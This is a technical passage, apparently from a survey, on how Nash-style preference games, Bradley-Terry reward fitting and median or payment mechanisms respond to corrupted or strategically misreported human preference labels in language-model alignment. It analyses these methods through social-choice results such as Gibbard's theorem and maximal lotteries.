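For the penalised game, we can bound the movement of the whole policy. Let P and P′ be preference matrices whose entries differ by at most ε, with penalised equilibria π and π′. Taking logarithms of the equilibrium formula gives, for every response y,

τ·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = P(y≻π) − c,

where c is the same for all responses. The corresponding equation holds for P′ and π′. Subtract it from the first, multiply by d(y) = π(y) − π′(y), and add up over all responses. The constants drop out because the differences d(y) sum to zero, which leaves

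τ·[KL(π, π′) + KL(π′, π)] = Σ d(y)·[P(y≻π) − P′(y≻π′)].

Now add and subtract P(y≻π′) inside the brackets on the right. One part of the sum becomes ΣΣ d(y)·d(z)·P(y≻z), and this is zero because P(y≻z) + P(z≻y) = 1 and the differences sum to zero. The other part, Σ d(y)·[P(y≻π′) − P′(y≻π′)], is at most ε times the L1 distance between the policies, which is the sum of the absolute differences |d(y)|. By Pinsker's inequality, each Kullback-Leibler divergence is at least half the square of that distance. So τ times the squared distance is at most ε times the distance, and

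‖π − π′‖₁ ≤ ε/τ.

Munos and colleagues use the same cancellation to prove that the penalised equilibrium is unique.

At τ = 0.25, flipping 1% of the labels on every pair moves the policy by at most 0.04 in L1 distance. That is two percentage points of probability, because L1 distance counts both the probability some responses lose and the probability others gain. The bound holds for any reference policy and any number of responses. For two evenly matched responses and a reference policy that gives them equal probability, the policy moves about half as far as the bound allows.

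IPO satisfies the same bound, because its exponent changes by at most ε/τ and its opponent stays fixed. Bradley-Terry fitting has no such bound that covers every reference policy, because the ratio of the policy's movement to ε can grow without limit. In the example where the reference gave b 99% of the time, one flip in 100 moved the policy by 0.34 at β = 1, which is 34 times ε. If a wins 9,999 of 10,000 comparisons and the reference gives b 99.99% of the time, one flip still moves the policy by about 0.33, although ε is 0.0001.

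### Near-tied cycles

Two policies can never be more than 2 apart in L1 distance, so the bound gives no information once τ is half of ε or less. A small change in the labels really can move the policy a long way, as a near-tied cycle shows. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 51 labels to 49. By symmetry, each response gets a third of the probability. Flipping two of the labels that favor a over b, which gives ε = 0.02, makes b the Condorcet winner.

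| τ | Bound on the L1 distance | Actual distance | Share of b after the flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 34% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.50 | 58% |
| 0.001 | 20 | 1.33 | 99.99% |
| 0 | none | 1.33 | 100% |

In the unpenalised game, the same two flips still move the policy by 1.33 when each pair has 10,000 labels split 5,001 to 4,999, even though ε is then only 0.0002. No fixed multiple of ε can bound the movement at τ = 0.

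Munos and colleagues give an example in which the equilibrium changes smoothly with the mix of raters. The majority preferences in that example form a cycle with margins of about a third, so a small change in the mix cannot reverse any of them. If the margins were only two percentage points, a small change could reverse a majority.

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) call this problem fragile consensus in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*. They report that PairRM, a model that compares two answers side by side, produced cycles in 1.4% of triples of real model outputs. PairRM is a substitute for human raters, and the figure does not distinguish nearly tied cycles from others.

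### How much the majority can lose

The strongest argument for the game is that it limits how much the majority can lose when false labels change the policy, rather than how far the policy moves. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) notes that an unpenalised equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy. False labels weaken that guarantee only by as much as they change the margins.

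Write M(y,z) for the true margin of y over z and M̃(y,z) for the margin after corruption, and suppose the two differ by at most δ for every pair. Let π̃ be an equilibrium of the corrupted game. Against any rival policy ν it has a corrupted margin of at least zero. Its true margin against ν is an average of the true margins M(y,z), weighted by how often π̃ gives y and ν gives z. Each of these is at least M̃(y,z) − δ, and therefore

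M(π̃, ν) ≥ M̃(π̃, ν) − δ ≥ −δ.

The policy loses to any rival by a true margin of at most δ, regardless of how far it has moved or how many responses there are.

In the narrow-majority example, the three flipped labels that replace a with b change the a–b margin from 0.04 to −0.02, so δ is 0.06. The new policy loses to a by the true margin of 0.04. Three labels were enough because the true margin was so small. In general, when a majority truly prefers a to b, making b the sure winner requires changing the margin by more than its true value, so the loss to a is always smaller than the change.

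Bradley-Terry fitting has no such guarantee. In an example with four responses and 100 labels per pair, response a beats b by 90 to 10 and beats both c and d by 60 to 40, while b beats both c and d by 99 to 1. Bradley-Terry ranks these responses by Borda score, which is 2.10 for a and 2.08 for b. Flipping two of the 600 labels, both from a to b, puts b first. Without penalties, the trained policy then always gives b, which loses to a by a true margin of 0.80, although δ is only 0.04. The policy trained on the game still always gives a. IPO fails in the same way if its opponent distribution is uniform and its penalty is small, because it also follows Borda scores. A linear payoff is enough for the ε/τ bound, but the majority-loss bound also requires the policy to be an equilibrium.

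Ahmed and colleagues train the policy to maximise its payoff against the worst combination of rival policy and preference matrix, where the matrix must lie within a fixed distance of the estimated one. For every matrix within that distance, the policy's win rate, ignoring the penalty, is then at least the best achievable worst-case value. This can improve on the ordinary guarantee. Suppose two responses appear tied, but the true margin could be δ either way. Always giving one response and mixing the two evenly are both equilibria of the tied game, but the first risks losing by δ and the second by only δ/2.

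The test used 60 artificial cycles of three responses. In each cycle, one response won its comparison with between 51.5% and 54% of preferences, and the other two won theirs with between 75% and 90%. The standard game policy's worst-case payoff, a win rate adjusted for the penalties, was about 0.032 below the best possible. Robust training closed 91% to 97% of such gaps when the change was the size the policy had been trained for. When the actual change was small, the policy trained for the largest of the three sizes did worse than the standard one.

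In a summarisation test with three outside language models as judges, the robust policy beat the standard game policy in five of six configurations, with one statistical tie. Ahmed and colleagues caution that their experiments do not verify the guarantees. They also varied the preference matrices and judges rather than falsifying labels, and compared only two kinds of game.

### Limits of the majority-loss bound

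The quantity δ is the largest change in any pair's margin, so a small share of false labels can make it large. With 100 responses and 100 labels per pair, 99 flips are 0.02% of the labels. If they all fall on one pair, δ is 1.98 and the bound is almost useless, since no margin can be worse than −1. The policy can actually reach that worst case. Suppose every rater prefers a to b, and b beats every other response. Then 51 flips, about 0.01% of the labels, make b beat a as well, so the policy always chooses b and loses to a by the full margin of 1. If each pair has only one label, a single flip changes a margin by 2.

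Spreading the false labels evenly across pairs would keep δ small, but a poisoner has no reason to do that, so this guarantee also needs a limit on the number of false labels per pair.

The penalty also weakens the guarantee. With a penalty, the true margin against a rival that always gives y can be as low as −(δ + 2τ·log(1/π_ref(y))). In the colour example at τ = 0.1, the honest policy already loses to "always blue" by about 0.07. If a long answer has a reference probability of e^(−100), the extra term equals 2 even at τ = 0.01. Ye and colleagues accordingly assume a penalty small enough to ignore when they state their guarantee that a policy within ε of the equilibrium value has a win rate of at least 0.5 − ε against any rival. Imperfect training can lower the margin by up to a further 2ε. A developer who raises τ to keep the policy stable gives up some of the majority's protection.

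Margins also don't measure how bad an outcome is. In the narrow-majority example, if the 52 raters who preferred a each lose 10 units of utility when the policy switches to b, and the other 48 each gain 1, average utility falls by 4.72. If the 52 each lose 1 and the 48 each gain 10, it rises by 4.28. The loss of margin is 0.04 in both cases. Score fitting can't measure this either, because a label records which response a rater prefers and not how strongly. It does give more weight to near-unanimous preferences, which helps if raters agree most about the worst answers.

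## Strategic raters in reward-based training, and the limit on every method

A developer can account for the strength of preferences by fitting a separate reward function to each rater's labels and adding the functions together, but this gives raters a reason to exaggerate.

### Exaggeration when the developer adds up rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse this kind of training with k raters. The developer describes each response by d numerical features, such as its length or its politeness. Each rater has a private list of weights, one per feature, and their utility from a response is the weighted sum of its features. A strategic rater labels responses using false weights. Honest labels also contain random errors, so no one can prove from a single label that a rater is lying.

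In the paper's simplest example, response a has the features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). Rater 1's true weights are (1, 0) and rater 2's are (0, 1). Assume both raters give enough labels for the developer to estimate their weights exactly.

| | Utility of a | Utility of b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, honest | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2, honest | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
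| Rater 1, reporting (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if rater 1 reports (1, −1) | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, a has the higher total and the trained policy gives a. If rater 1 labels as though their weights were (1, −1), b appears to have the higher total, so the policy gives b. Rater 1's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and rater 2's falls from 0.5 to 0. Rater 1 only had to claim to dislike the feature that rater 2 values, and never overstated how much they like b.

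This example proves that Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximises a cautious estimate of the raters' combined utility, is not strategyproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the same for MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the utility of the worst-off rater. Suppose rater 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2) instead. Response a then gives both raters 0.5, while b gives rater 2 only 0.375, so MaxMin-RLHF chooses a if both raters report honestly. If rater 1 reports (1, −1), a appears to give rater 1 zero utility, so b has the higher minimum and the method chooses it instead.

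A rater's lie can reduce total utility by far more than the liar gains. In another example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, every rater except the liar values only the first feature, and response a consists almost entirely of that feature. Response b has a trace of a second feature, which only the liar values, and a large amount of a third, which nobody values. The liar claims to care intensely about the third feature, and Pessimistic Social Welfare switches to b. If we set the size limits in the example to 1 and the trace to 0.01, total utility falls from almost 1 to 0.01, and the liar gains 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that a single strategic rater can cause an almost arbitrarily large loss. Their examples do not include a Nash-style method.

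### One vote per comparison

In the two-rater example, rater 1 also gains by exaggerating under the preference game. An honest rater 1 prefers b by 0.25, so under the Bradley-Terry model they label a as better in σ(−0.25) = 44% of comparisons. Rater 2 does so in σ(0.5) = 62%. If each supplies half the labels, P(a≻b) is about 0.53 and the unpenalised game gives a. If rater 1 labels according to the false weights (1, −1), P(a≻b) falls to 0.47, and if they choose b every time, it falls to 0.31. In both cases the game gives b.

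But rater 1 can exaggerate only so far, because the most extreme option is to answer b in every comparison. Suppose 999 raters share rater 2's preferences and only one has rater 1's. By always answering b, that rater lowers P(a≻b) by about 0.0004, which doesn't change the result. If the developer adds up rewards and sets no limit on the weights, the same rater can report (1, −999) and outweigh everyone else. A rater who really had those weights would also answer b practically every time, so the labels can't distinguish the two, and the estimated weights depend on the limit the developer sets.

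A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled labels has the same limit as the preference game, because both depend on the labels only through the win rates. Protection against extreme exaggeration therefore comes from pooling the labels, so a developer can get it without a preference game.

Exaggeration also depends on honest raters being inconsistent. If rater 1 always labels their preferred response as the better one, they already answer b every time and cannot exaggerate. With only two responses, no other lie can help either, because under both methods, raising a response's share of the labels never makes the trained model give it less often.

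With a third response, other lies become possible even if raters are perfectly consistent. In the colour example, false green-over-red labels made score fitting switch to blue. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) showed that such incentives to lie arise more generally when reward fitting implicitly follows Borda's rule. Their setting has hidden context, meaning that a rater's preference between responses depends on information missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is.

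### Why some lie always pays

Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975) proved that a voting rule that never uses chance and can produce three or more outcomes is strategyproof only if it always follows the same voter. The trained policy can use chance, so this theorem does not cover every training method. Gibbard later proved a version that does. In that version, a rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by lying, whatever their utility function. Any such rule is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on one voter's ballot alone or can only choose between two fixed outcomes.

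Suppose the rule must also choose an outcome with certainty if every voter ranks it first. With three or more outcomes, the only kind of rule left is random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and chooses that voter's favourite.

If every rater ranks the same response first, the unpenalised preference game always gives that response, but the game is not a random dictatorship. A response that 51% of raters rank first is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability, whereas a random dictatorship that picks each rater with equal probability would give it 51%. Some rater must therefore be able to gain by lying in some data set. The same argument applies to unpenalised Bradley-Terry fitting, which is also not a random dictatorship.

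Changing the payoff or the scoring formula won't solve this as long as the method uses only the preference matrix. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that no such method can implement a random dictatorship, because different sets of rankings can produce the same matrix. For instance, if half the raters rank a, b, c and the other half rank c, b, a, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank b, a, c and the other half rank c, a, b. A random dictatorship that picks each rater with equal probability would choose a with probability 1/2 in the first case and 0 in the second. A developer who wants to use a random dictatorship has to record which rater gave which label.

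Strategyproofness can also greatly reduce total utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves no more than about 1/k of the best possible total utility. For example, suppose ten raters each have a different favourite, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, but all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them. Always choosing the shared second choice gives a total utility of 9.9. Random dictatorship never chooses it and gives about 1.

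Gibbard's theorem also allows rules that choose between two fixed responses, one of which might be the compromise. The proof therefore includes many potential compromises. Each two-response rule can choose at most two of them, so the lottery must give at least one a low probability, and the raters might all rank that one second.

In this example, the unpenalised game and score fitting both give the compromise, which beats every favourite by nine votes to one. They achieve nearly all the available utility because they use the raters' lower-ranked choices, which are also the choices that raters can gain by misreporting.

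The 1/k limit also applies to Nash-style methods, with or without the penalty. A version of the preference game that no rater could manipulate would have the same worst case. Positive results about maximal lotteries must therefore restrict the raters' preferences or use a narrower definition of gain. The theorems establish only that a profitable lie exists, not how often one arises, how much a rater gains from it or whether a rater could find it.

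*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* adapts a result by Barberà and Peleg (1990) to describe strategyproof methods. For each rater, the other raters' reports fix a menu of possible outcomes, and a strategyproof method must give the rater their favourite item on it. In the two-rater example, rater 1 can get either a or b by changing their report, so both are on the menu. A strategyproof method with that menu would have to choose b, rater 1's favourite, even though rater 2 loses more than rater 1 gains.

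The same paper considers a model that chooses between two options on each query. If the developer keeps only the direction of each rater's preference and holds a separate vote on each query, raters cannot gain by exaggerating. Random dictatorship also prevents this, and the paper proves that a single model can reproduce its average effect on every rater if their utilities are linear in the features.

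Ordinary pooled training can approach random dictatorship in this setting if raters label consistently and each rater's share of the labels is the same on every query. When 60% of raters prefer *a*, the fitted probability that *a* beats *b* is 0.6. A model that outputs *a* 60% of the time acts, on average, as though it followed a randomly chosen rater. A model trained to strongly maximise the score outputs *a* almost every time, so the resemblance to random dictatorship depends on sampling from the fitted probabilities.

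### Replacing the average with a median

To avoid the 1/k limit, a developer has to rule out some of the conflicts that produce it. Kleine Buening and colleagues do this with a method they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is the set of weights that makes a rater's labels most likely. It has four steps:

1. Fit a Bradley-Terry model to each rater's labels separately, which gives an estimate of that rater's weights.
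2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, meaning a region that probably contains the weights behind the labels. The region shrinks as the rater supplies more labels.
3. Pick one point from each rater's region and take the median of each weight across raters. All the possible picks together give a set of plausible medians.
4. Work out each policy's lowest utility under any of those medians, and choose the policy whose lowest utility is highest.

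The median prevents raters from gaining by exaggerating. Suppose three raters give a feature the weights −1, 1 and 2. If the third reports 200 instead, the average rises from 0.67 to about 67, but the median stays at 1. The first rater wants less of the feature and can change the median only by reporting a weight above 1, which would move it further from what they want.

With several features, this works only if a policy can raise or lower each feature without changing the others. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the average feature values policies can reach form a hyperrectangle, a box in d dimensions. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum or minimum according to the sign of its median weight, so each feature becomes a vote between two outcomes. The 1/k example violates the assumption, because a policy that gives one rater's favourite more often must give the other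 raters' favourites less often.

The responses a and b from the two-rater example violate it too, and a rater can then gain by lying. Suppose three raters have the weights (0.6, 0.2), (0, 0.35) and (1, 0.9). The median weights are (0.6, 0.35), so a wins by 0.475 to 0.45. If the first rater claims that their first weight is 1, the medians become (1, 0.35), and b wins by 0.75 to 0.675. This raises the first rater's true utility from 0.40 to 0.45, although the other two raters prefer a. If all three label consistently, the preference game selects a whatever the first rater reports, because the other two raters form a majority for a.

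When the box assumption holds and the developer knows the reported weights exactly, the median method is fully strategyproof. Estimating the weights from labels makes it only approximately so. With high probability, rater i can gain at most an amount of order

κ_i·√(d/n),

ignoring constants and logarithms, where n is the number of comparisons each rater labels. Four times as many labels per rater halve the limit.

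The coefficient κ_i measures how poorly rater i's comparisons cover the features of the policies that training could produce. If a feature barely varies across those comparisons, the labels reveal little about its weight, and κ_i is large. The comparisons must cover every policy that training could produce, not just the best one, because a liar may steer training towards a different one. Raters cannot change κ_i through their answers, since it depends only on the responses they see, but a developer who chooses comparisons carelessly can make κ_i so large that the guarantee is useless.

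Estimation error can turn a slightly positive weight into a negative one, so a rater may exaggerate a weight to make its sign clear. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this exaggeration does not weaken their welfare guarantee, and that a rater whose strategy is never worse than any other will not reverse a weight's sign.

The median also costs some welfare. If the raters are honest, the shortfall in average utility from the best policy is at most of the order

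√(d/k) + k·√(d/n),

again ignoring constants, logarithms and a factor for coverage. The first term is the price of using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second comes from estimating every rater's weights separately, and it grows with the number of raters. To keep it constant when k doubles, each rater has to label four times as many comparisons, which makes eight times as many in total. The factor k remains even if all the raters have the same preferences.

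The first term also assumes that the median approaches the average in a large group, but it may not when preferences are lopsided. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +3, the average weight is +0.6, but the median is −1 however many raters there are. The median method then minimises the feature, as a majority vote would, even though increasing it would raise total utility.

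With enough labels and raters, and under the other assumptions, the method achieves nearly all of the best possible utility, compared with 1/k of it in the unrestricted case. These guarantees are theoretical, and the abstract of the published NeurIPS version mentions no experiments. The method also requires a record of which rater supplied each label, so a developer could not apply it to a pooled preference matrix.

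### Paying raters to be honest

Payments are another way around Gibbard's theorems, which assume that a voting rule can reward people only through the outcome. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers two families of payment scheme. The first uses the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss their report causes the others.

In the two-rater example, an honest rater 1 pays nothing, because rater 2 gets their preferred response a. If rater 1 reports (1, −1) and the method switches to b, rater 2 loses 0.5 and rater 1 must pay that amount. Response b is worth only 0.25 more to rater 1 than a, so lying leaves them 0.25 worse off. This assumes that the developer can express money and utility in the same units and can collect the charge, perhaps by reducing the rater's fee.

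VCG normally requires people to report numerical values. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts it to people who only compare options, but for resource allocation rather than language model training.

The second family, peer prediction, pays raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers, so the developer does not need to know the correct answer. When raters really disagree, a simple bonus for agreement can reward false labels. In the colour example, suppose each person is paid for agreeing with another randomly chosen person. Someone who prefers red to blue agrees with one of the other four people if they are honest and with three if they lie. Bayesian truth serum, another scheme in the survey, tries to correct for this incentive to lie by also asking raters to predict the others' answers and rewarding answers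 that turn out to be more common than predicted.

Some proposals combine pay with influence over many rounds. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) defines a weighting rule as truthful if honest workers gain more influence or payment in the long run than they would by misreporting. It also requires the average loss from imperfect weighting to approach zero over time. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, also account for the rater's effort, since careless answers can spoil the data as much as dishonest ones. None of these payments will deter a rater who values a change in the model more than the money at stake.

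### Limiting what a group can gain

Kim and colleagues leave some incentive to lie but try to limit the effect of lying. They group raters by favourite response. Whatever a group reports, the probability of its favourite must stay below a limit that rises linearly with the group's share of raters and reaches 1 only when the group includes everyone.

Random dictatorship with equal chances meets this requirement in its strongest form, because a group with 20% of the raters can never get more than 20% of the probability. Bradley-Terry fitting and the preference game both fail it when unpenalised. With two responses, a group of 51% gets its favourite every time under either method, even if everyone is honest. Criticising the methods for this failure is therefore partly criticising majority rule, and Kim and colleagues say their requirement differs from strategyproofness.

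The paper's own method uses the preference matrix to find each response's lowest win rate against any other response. This rate is also an upper limit on the share of raters who could rank that response first. The policy then gives each response with a probability proportional to its lowest rate. In the colour example, the lowest rates are 0.4 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0 for green, so the policy gives red 40% of the time and blue 60%, matching the shares of people who rank each first. If two of the people who prefer blue falsely put green above red, green's lowest rate rises to 0.4. Blue then falls to 43%, with red and green at 29% each, which leaves the two people who lied worse off.

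Members of a group already vote for their favourite in every comparison, so lying cannot raise its lowest win rate. They can only lower the rates of other responses, and each of those stays at least as high as the share of raters who rank that response first. For a group with share w whose favourite has the lowest win rate u, the favourite's probability can therefore never exceed

u/(u + 1 − w).

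If w is 0.2 and u is 0.5, the limit is 38%. For any u, the limit is at most (1 + w)/2, which is 60% when w is 0.2. That is a loose guarantee for a fifth of the raters, but it doesn't require the developer to know who belongs to which group.

The developer gives up some majority rule in return, because Kim and colleagues prove that no method can always choose the Condorcet winner and also guarantee every group's favourite a positive fraction of the group's share. They add a setting that gradually moves the policy towards responses with higher win rates against their strongest competitor. At its extreme, the method always chooses a Condorcet winner if there is one.

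The researchers also measured how far a group could shift the policy towards its favourite by lying under each approach. They used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens data set and drew 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs. The average shift was 0.0611 under ordinary reward-based training and 0.0124 under the preference game, about a fifth as much. Under the researchers' own method, at an intermediate setting, it was about 0.0009.

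This comparison supports the view that strategic raters have less leverage in the game. The game's policy also performed almost as well, winning 77.1% of comparisons against a randomly chosen film, compared with 77.8% for reward-based training. But the evidence covers one small set of fixed options, and some groups may gain much more than the average. Kim and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but compared their method only with DPO and measured win rates and proportionality, not the gain from lying.

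## What is proved about lying under maximal lotteries

Gibbard's theorem applies to raters who maximize expected utility. Most of the favourable theorems about maximal lotteries instead assume that, if one response is drawn from each of two lotteries, a rater prefers the lottery that is more likely to give the better response. This is the pairwise comparison (PC) criterion. Suppose a rater ranks b first, a second and c third. Under PC, getting each response a third of the time is as good as always getting a, however strongly the rater prefers b to a, because the lottery is as likely to give something better than a as something worse.

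### When the honest labels have a Condorcet winner

*Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System* (Hoang, 2017) studies the version of maximal lotteries that uses only the sign of each margin, and proves that it is Condorcet-proof. When the honest labels have a Condorcet winner, the rule chooses it, and raters who share one ranking and judge lotteries by PC cannot gain by lying together.

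The proof depends on which majorities the liars can reverse. Let a be the honest Condorcet winner. The liars already vote for every response they prefer to a, so lying cannot help those responses against a, and a still beats them all. Only responses that the liars rank below a can start to beat it. The lottery computed from the false labels is an equilibrium, so it cannot lose to a policy that always answers a. When only the direction of each majority counts, not its size, this means that the lottery gives at least as much probability to responses that now beat a as to responses that a still beats. The lottery is therefore at least as likely to give the liars something worse than a as something better, however many of them lie.

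Few other rules are Condorcet-proof. Hoang considers pairwise rules, which use only the margins. When a data set has no ties and its absolute margins add up to less than 1 across all pairs, every Condorcet-proof pairwise rule must give the same lottery as Hoang's rule. Among rules that use only the signs of the margins, Hoang's is the only Condorcet-proof one.

To see why, suppose a pairwise rule gives a lottery other than the equilibrium on such data. Then some response x beats that lottery, which means the lottery gives more probability to responses that x beats than to responses that beat x. A bloc of raters who rank everything x beats above x, and everything that beats x below x, would prefer the lottery to x. Hoang constructs honest labels under which x is the Condorcet winner and the bloc gains by lying to produce the observed margins.

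### Majorities or margins

Fishburn classified voting rules by the information they use. C1 rules use only the winner of each majority comparison, while C2 rules also use the margins. Hoang's rule is C1 and the preference game is C2, so his theorem does not automatically apply to Nash-style training.

Brandl, Brandt and Stricker (2018), in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, treat the two schemes as members of one family. Each scheme transforms the margins with a non-decreasing function that treats wins and losses symmetrically, then solves the resulting game. They prove that if a Condorcet winner exists, no single voter can gain by lying, as judged by PC, under any of these schemes. They omit the proof for lack of space, but for the preference game it takes only a few lines, which also show what changes when a rater supplies many labels.

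Suppose a rater, or a bloc with one ranking, supplies at most a share w of the labels on any pair and would honestly label every pair by that ranking. Let m be the smallest margin by which a, the Condorcet winner, beats another response. Each response the rater prefers to a still loses to a by at least m after the lie. Against a response the rater ranks below a, the margin of a can fall by up to 2w. The new equilibrium lottery q cannot lose to a on the false labels, so

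q(better)·m ≤ q(worse)·(2w − m),

where q(better) and q(worse) are the probabilities of responses that the rater ranks above and below a. If w is no larger than m, q(better) cannot exceed q(worse), and the rater does not gain by PC. One voter among n has w = 1/n, and a Condorcet winner leads every rival by at least one vote, so m is at least 1/n. For a rater with 1% of the labels, it is enough that the winner beats every rival by 50.5% to 49.5%.

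A larger bloc can gain. Hoang gives an example with 15 raters in which some gain by lying under Schulze's method, another rule that always selects a Condorcet winner. With the responses relabelled, seven raters rank b > a > c, three rank a > b > c, three rank a > c > b, and two rank c > a > b. Response a beats b by 8 to 7 and c by 13 to 2. The seven raters who want b then falsely report b > c > a. Now c beats a by 9 to 6, while a still beats b and b still beats c by 10 to 5, so the three responses form a cycle.

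| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest labels, all three methods | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| After the lie, Hoang's rule | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After the lie, preference game | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| After the lie, Bradley-Terry fitting | 0% | 100% | 0% |

These figures leave out the penalties. In the preference game, the liars get b three times as often as c, so they gain by PC. They gain in expected utility if their preference for b over a is more than a third as strong as their preference for a over c. Under Hoang's rule, b and c are equally likely, and the liars gain nothing by PC.

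The same lie helps the liars far more under score fitting. Seven false labels lower a's Borda score from 1.40 to 0.93 and leave b's at 1.13, so b, the liars' favourite, wins every time. Five liars would have been enough for b to win. In the preference game, five liars change nothing and six make b and c equally likely, so it takes seven to produce a gain by PC.

### Liars with different rankings

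Hoang's theorem guarantees protection against only one bloc of liars at a time. Liars who want different responses can still help each other, as in the example with seven raters and four responses in the proof of his main impossibility result.

| Raters | Honest ranking | Reported ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, c, a, d | b, c, d, a |
| 1 | d, b, a, c | d, b, c, a |
| 1 | b, a, c, d | the same |
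| 2 | c, a, d, b | the same |
| 2 | d, a, b, c | the same |

On the honest rankings, response a beats each other response by 4 to 3. The two liars each move a from third place to last, so a loses to c and d, while b, c and d form a cycle. Hoang's rule then gives b, c and d a probability of 1/3 each, and the preference game gives 1/7 to b and 3/7 each to c and d. The first liar prefers b and c to a, and the second prefers b and d to a. Each liar therefore has a 2/3 chance under Hoang's rule, and a 4/7 chance in the preference game, of getting a response they prefer to a.

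Hoang proves that every rule that always selects a Condorcet winner allows such a coalition to gain in some data set. He first shows that a rule that is safe against blocs with a single ranking must give b, c and d a probability of one third each on these reports, and the two liars gain from that lottery.

The problem does not arise for Hoang's rule when preferences have a one-dimensional structure and there is a unique median rater. Preferences are single-peaked if the responses lie on a line, such as from shortest to longest, and each rater likes a response less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. They are single-crossing if the raters can be ordered so that, for any two responses, the preference between them switches at most once along the order. In both cases, the unique median rater's favourite is the Condorcet winner, and Hoang proves that no coalition can gain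 by PC, even if its members report rankings that do not fit the structure.

The proof for single-peaked preferences first shows that all the liars must be on the same side of the median, say the right. They agree with the majority that the winner is better than everything to its left, so they cannot reverse those results. Let y be the first response to the right that beats the winner on the false labels. At least one liar must have honestly preferred the winner to y, since otherwise lying could not have reversed that majority. This liar also prefers the winner to everything beyond y, so any response this liar likes better than the winner lies between the winner and y. The winner still beats all of those responses, so by the same reasoning as before, this liar does not gain.

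Moulin's median rule is also strategyproof for single-peaked preferences, but unlike Hoang's rule, it requires everyone to agree where each response lies on the line and has to forbid rankings that do not fit. The preference game is not strategyproof for single-peaked preferences. The 15 raters in the earlier example have such preferences along the line b, a, c, and the seven who lied gained by it.

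### Other ways to define a gain

Under PC, raters can have preferences that no utility function could produce. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) gives the example of someone who ranks a, b, c, d from best to worst. This person is indifferent between getting b for certain and an even chance of a or d, and between that gamble and an even chance of b or c. Yet they prefer getting b for certain to an even chance of b or c. Hoang's theorem does not conflict with Gibbard's because PC allows such preferences.

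Stochastic dominance is a more demanding test. One lottery dominates another if it gives at least as high an expected utility under every utility function that fits the rater's ranking. The test can't rank many pairs of lotteries, because which one is better depends on how strongly the rater prefers one response to another. A lie that leads to a dominating lottery benefits the rater however strong those preferences are. It also counts as a gain by PC, so the results for Condorcet winners rule it out too.

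Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong also define a restricted form of PC, PC1, which compares two lotteries only if one of them always gives the same response. They report that under maximal lotteries a single voter can never gain by lying, as measured by PC1, if the rule breaks ties in favour of lotteries that mix responses. When the honest result is a Condorcet winner, this follows from the inequality above. Applying the same inequality to the honest lottery instead of the false one shows that a voter also cannot gain by creating a Condorcet winner. PC1 does not cover lies that replace one mixed lottery with another.

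Under maximal lotteries, a rater can sometimes raise their expected utility, the test used in earlier sections, by lying, even when there is a Condorcet winner. Suppose three raters rank the responses b, a, c; a, b, c; and c, a, b. Response a beats both others by 2 to 1. If the first rater reports b, c, a instead, the majorities form a cycle with equal margins, and the maximal lottery picks each response with probability 1/3. If b is worth 1 to this rater, a is worth 0.2 and c is worth 0, the lie raises their expected utility from 0.2 to 0.4. Bradley-Terry fitting also ranks a first on the honest labels and gives all three responses equal scores after the lie. With a penalty and a uniform reference policy, the lie therefore produces the same lottery.

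| Test for a gain | With a Condorcet winner | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | no voter can gain | a voter may gain |
| PC | no voter can gain | a voter may gain |
| PC1 | no voter can gain | no voter can gain |
| Expected utility | a voter may gain | a voter may gain |

The table describes the unpenalised preference game when one voter lies and each voter reports a full ranking.

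In the three-rater example, the lie helps the rater because it leaves no Condorcet winner. If every possible set of reports had a Condorcet winner, always choosing it would leave no coalition able to gain by lying, under expected utility too. A coalition that prefers some other response y to the winner already votes for y, so the winner would still beat y whatever the coalition reported. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023) prove in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* that, for an odd number of voters, the only strategyproof rules on such data that let every response win outright for some reports are mixtures of this rule and dictatorships. If profiles without a Condorcet winner are added and the enlarged set is suitably connected, only random dictatorships remain. A developer cannot stop raters from reporting a cycle, so the guarantee for choosing the Condorcet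 winner does not cover real training.

### A sure gain in a cycle

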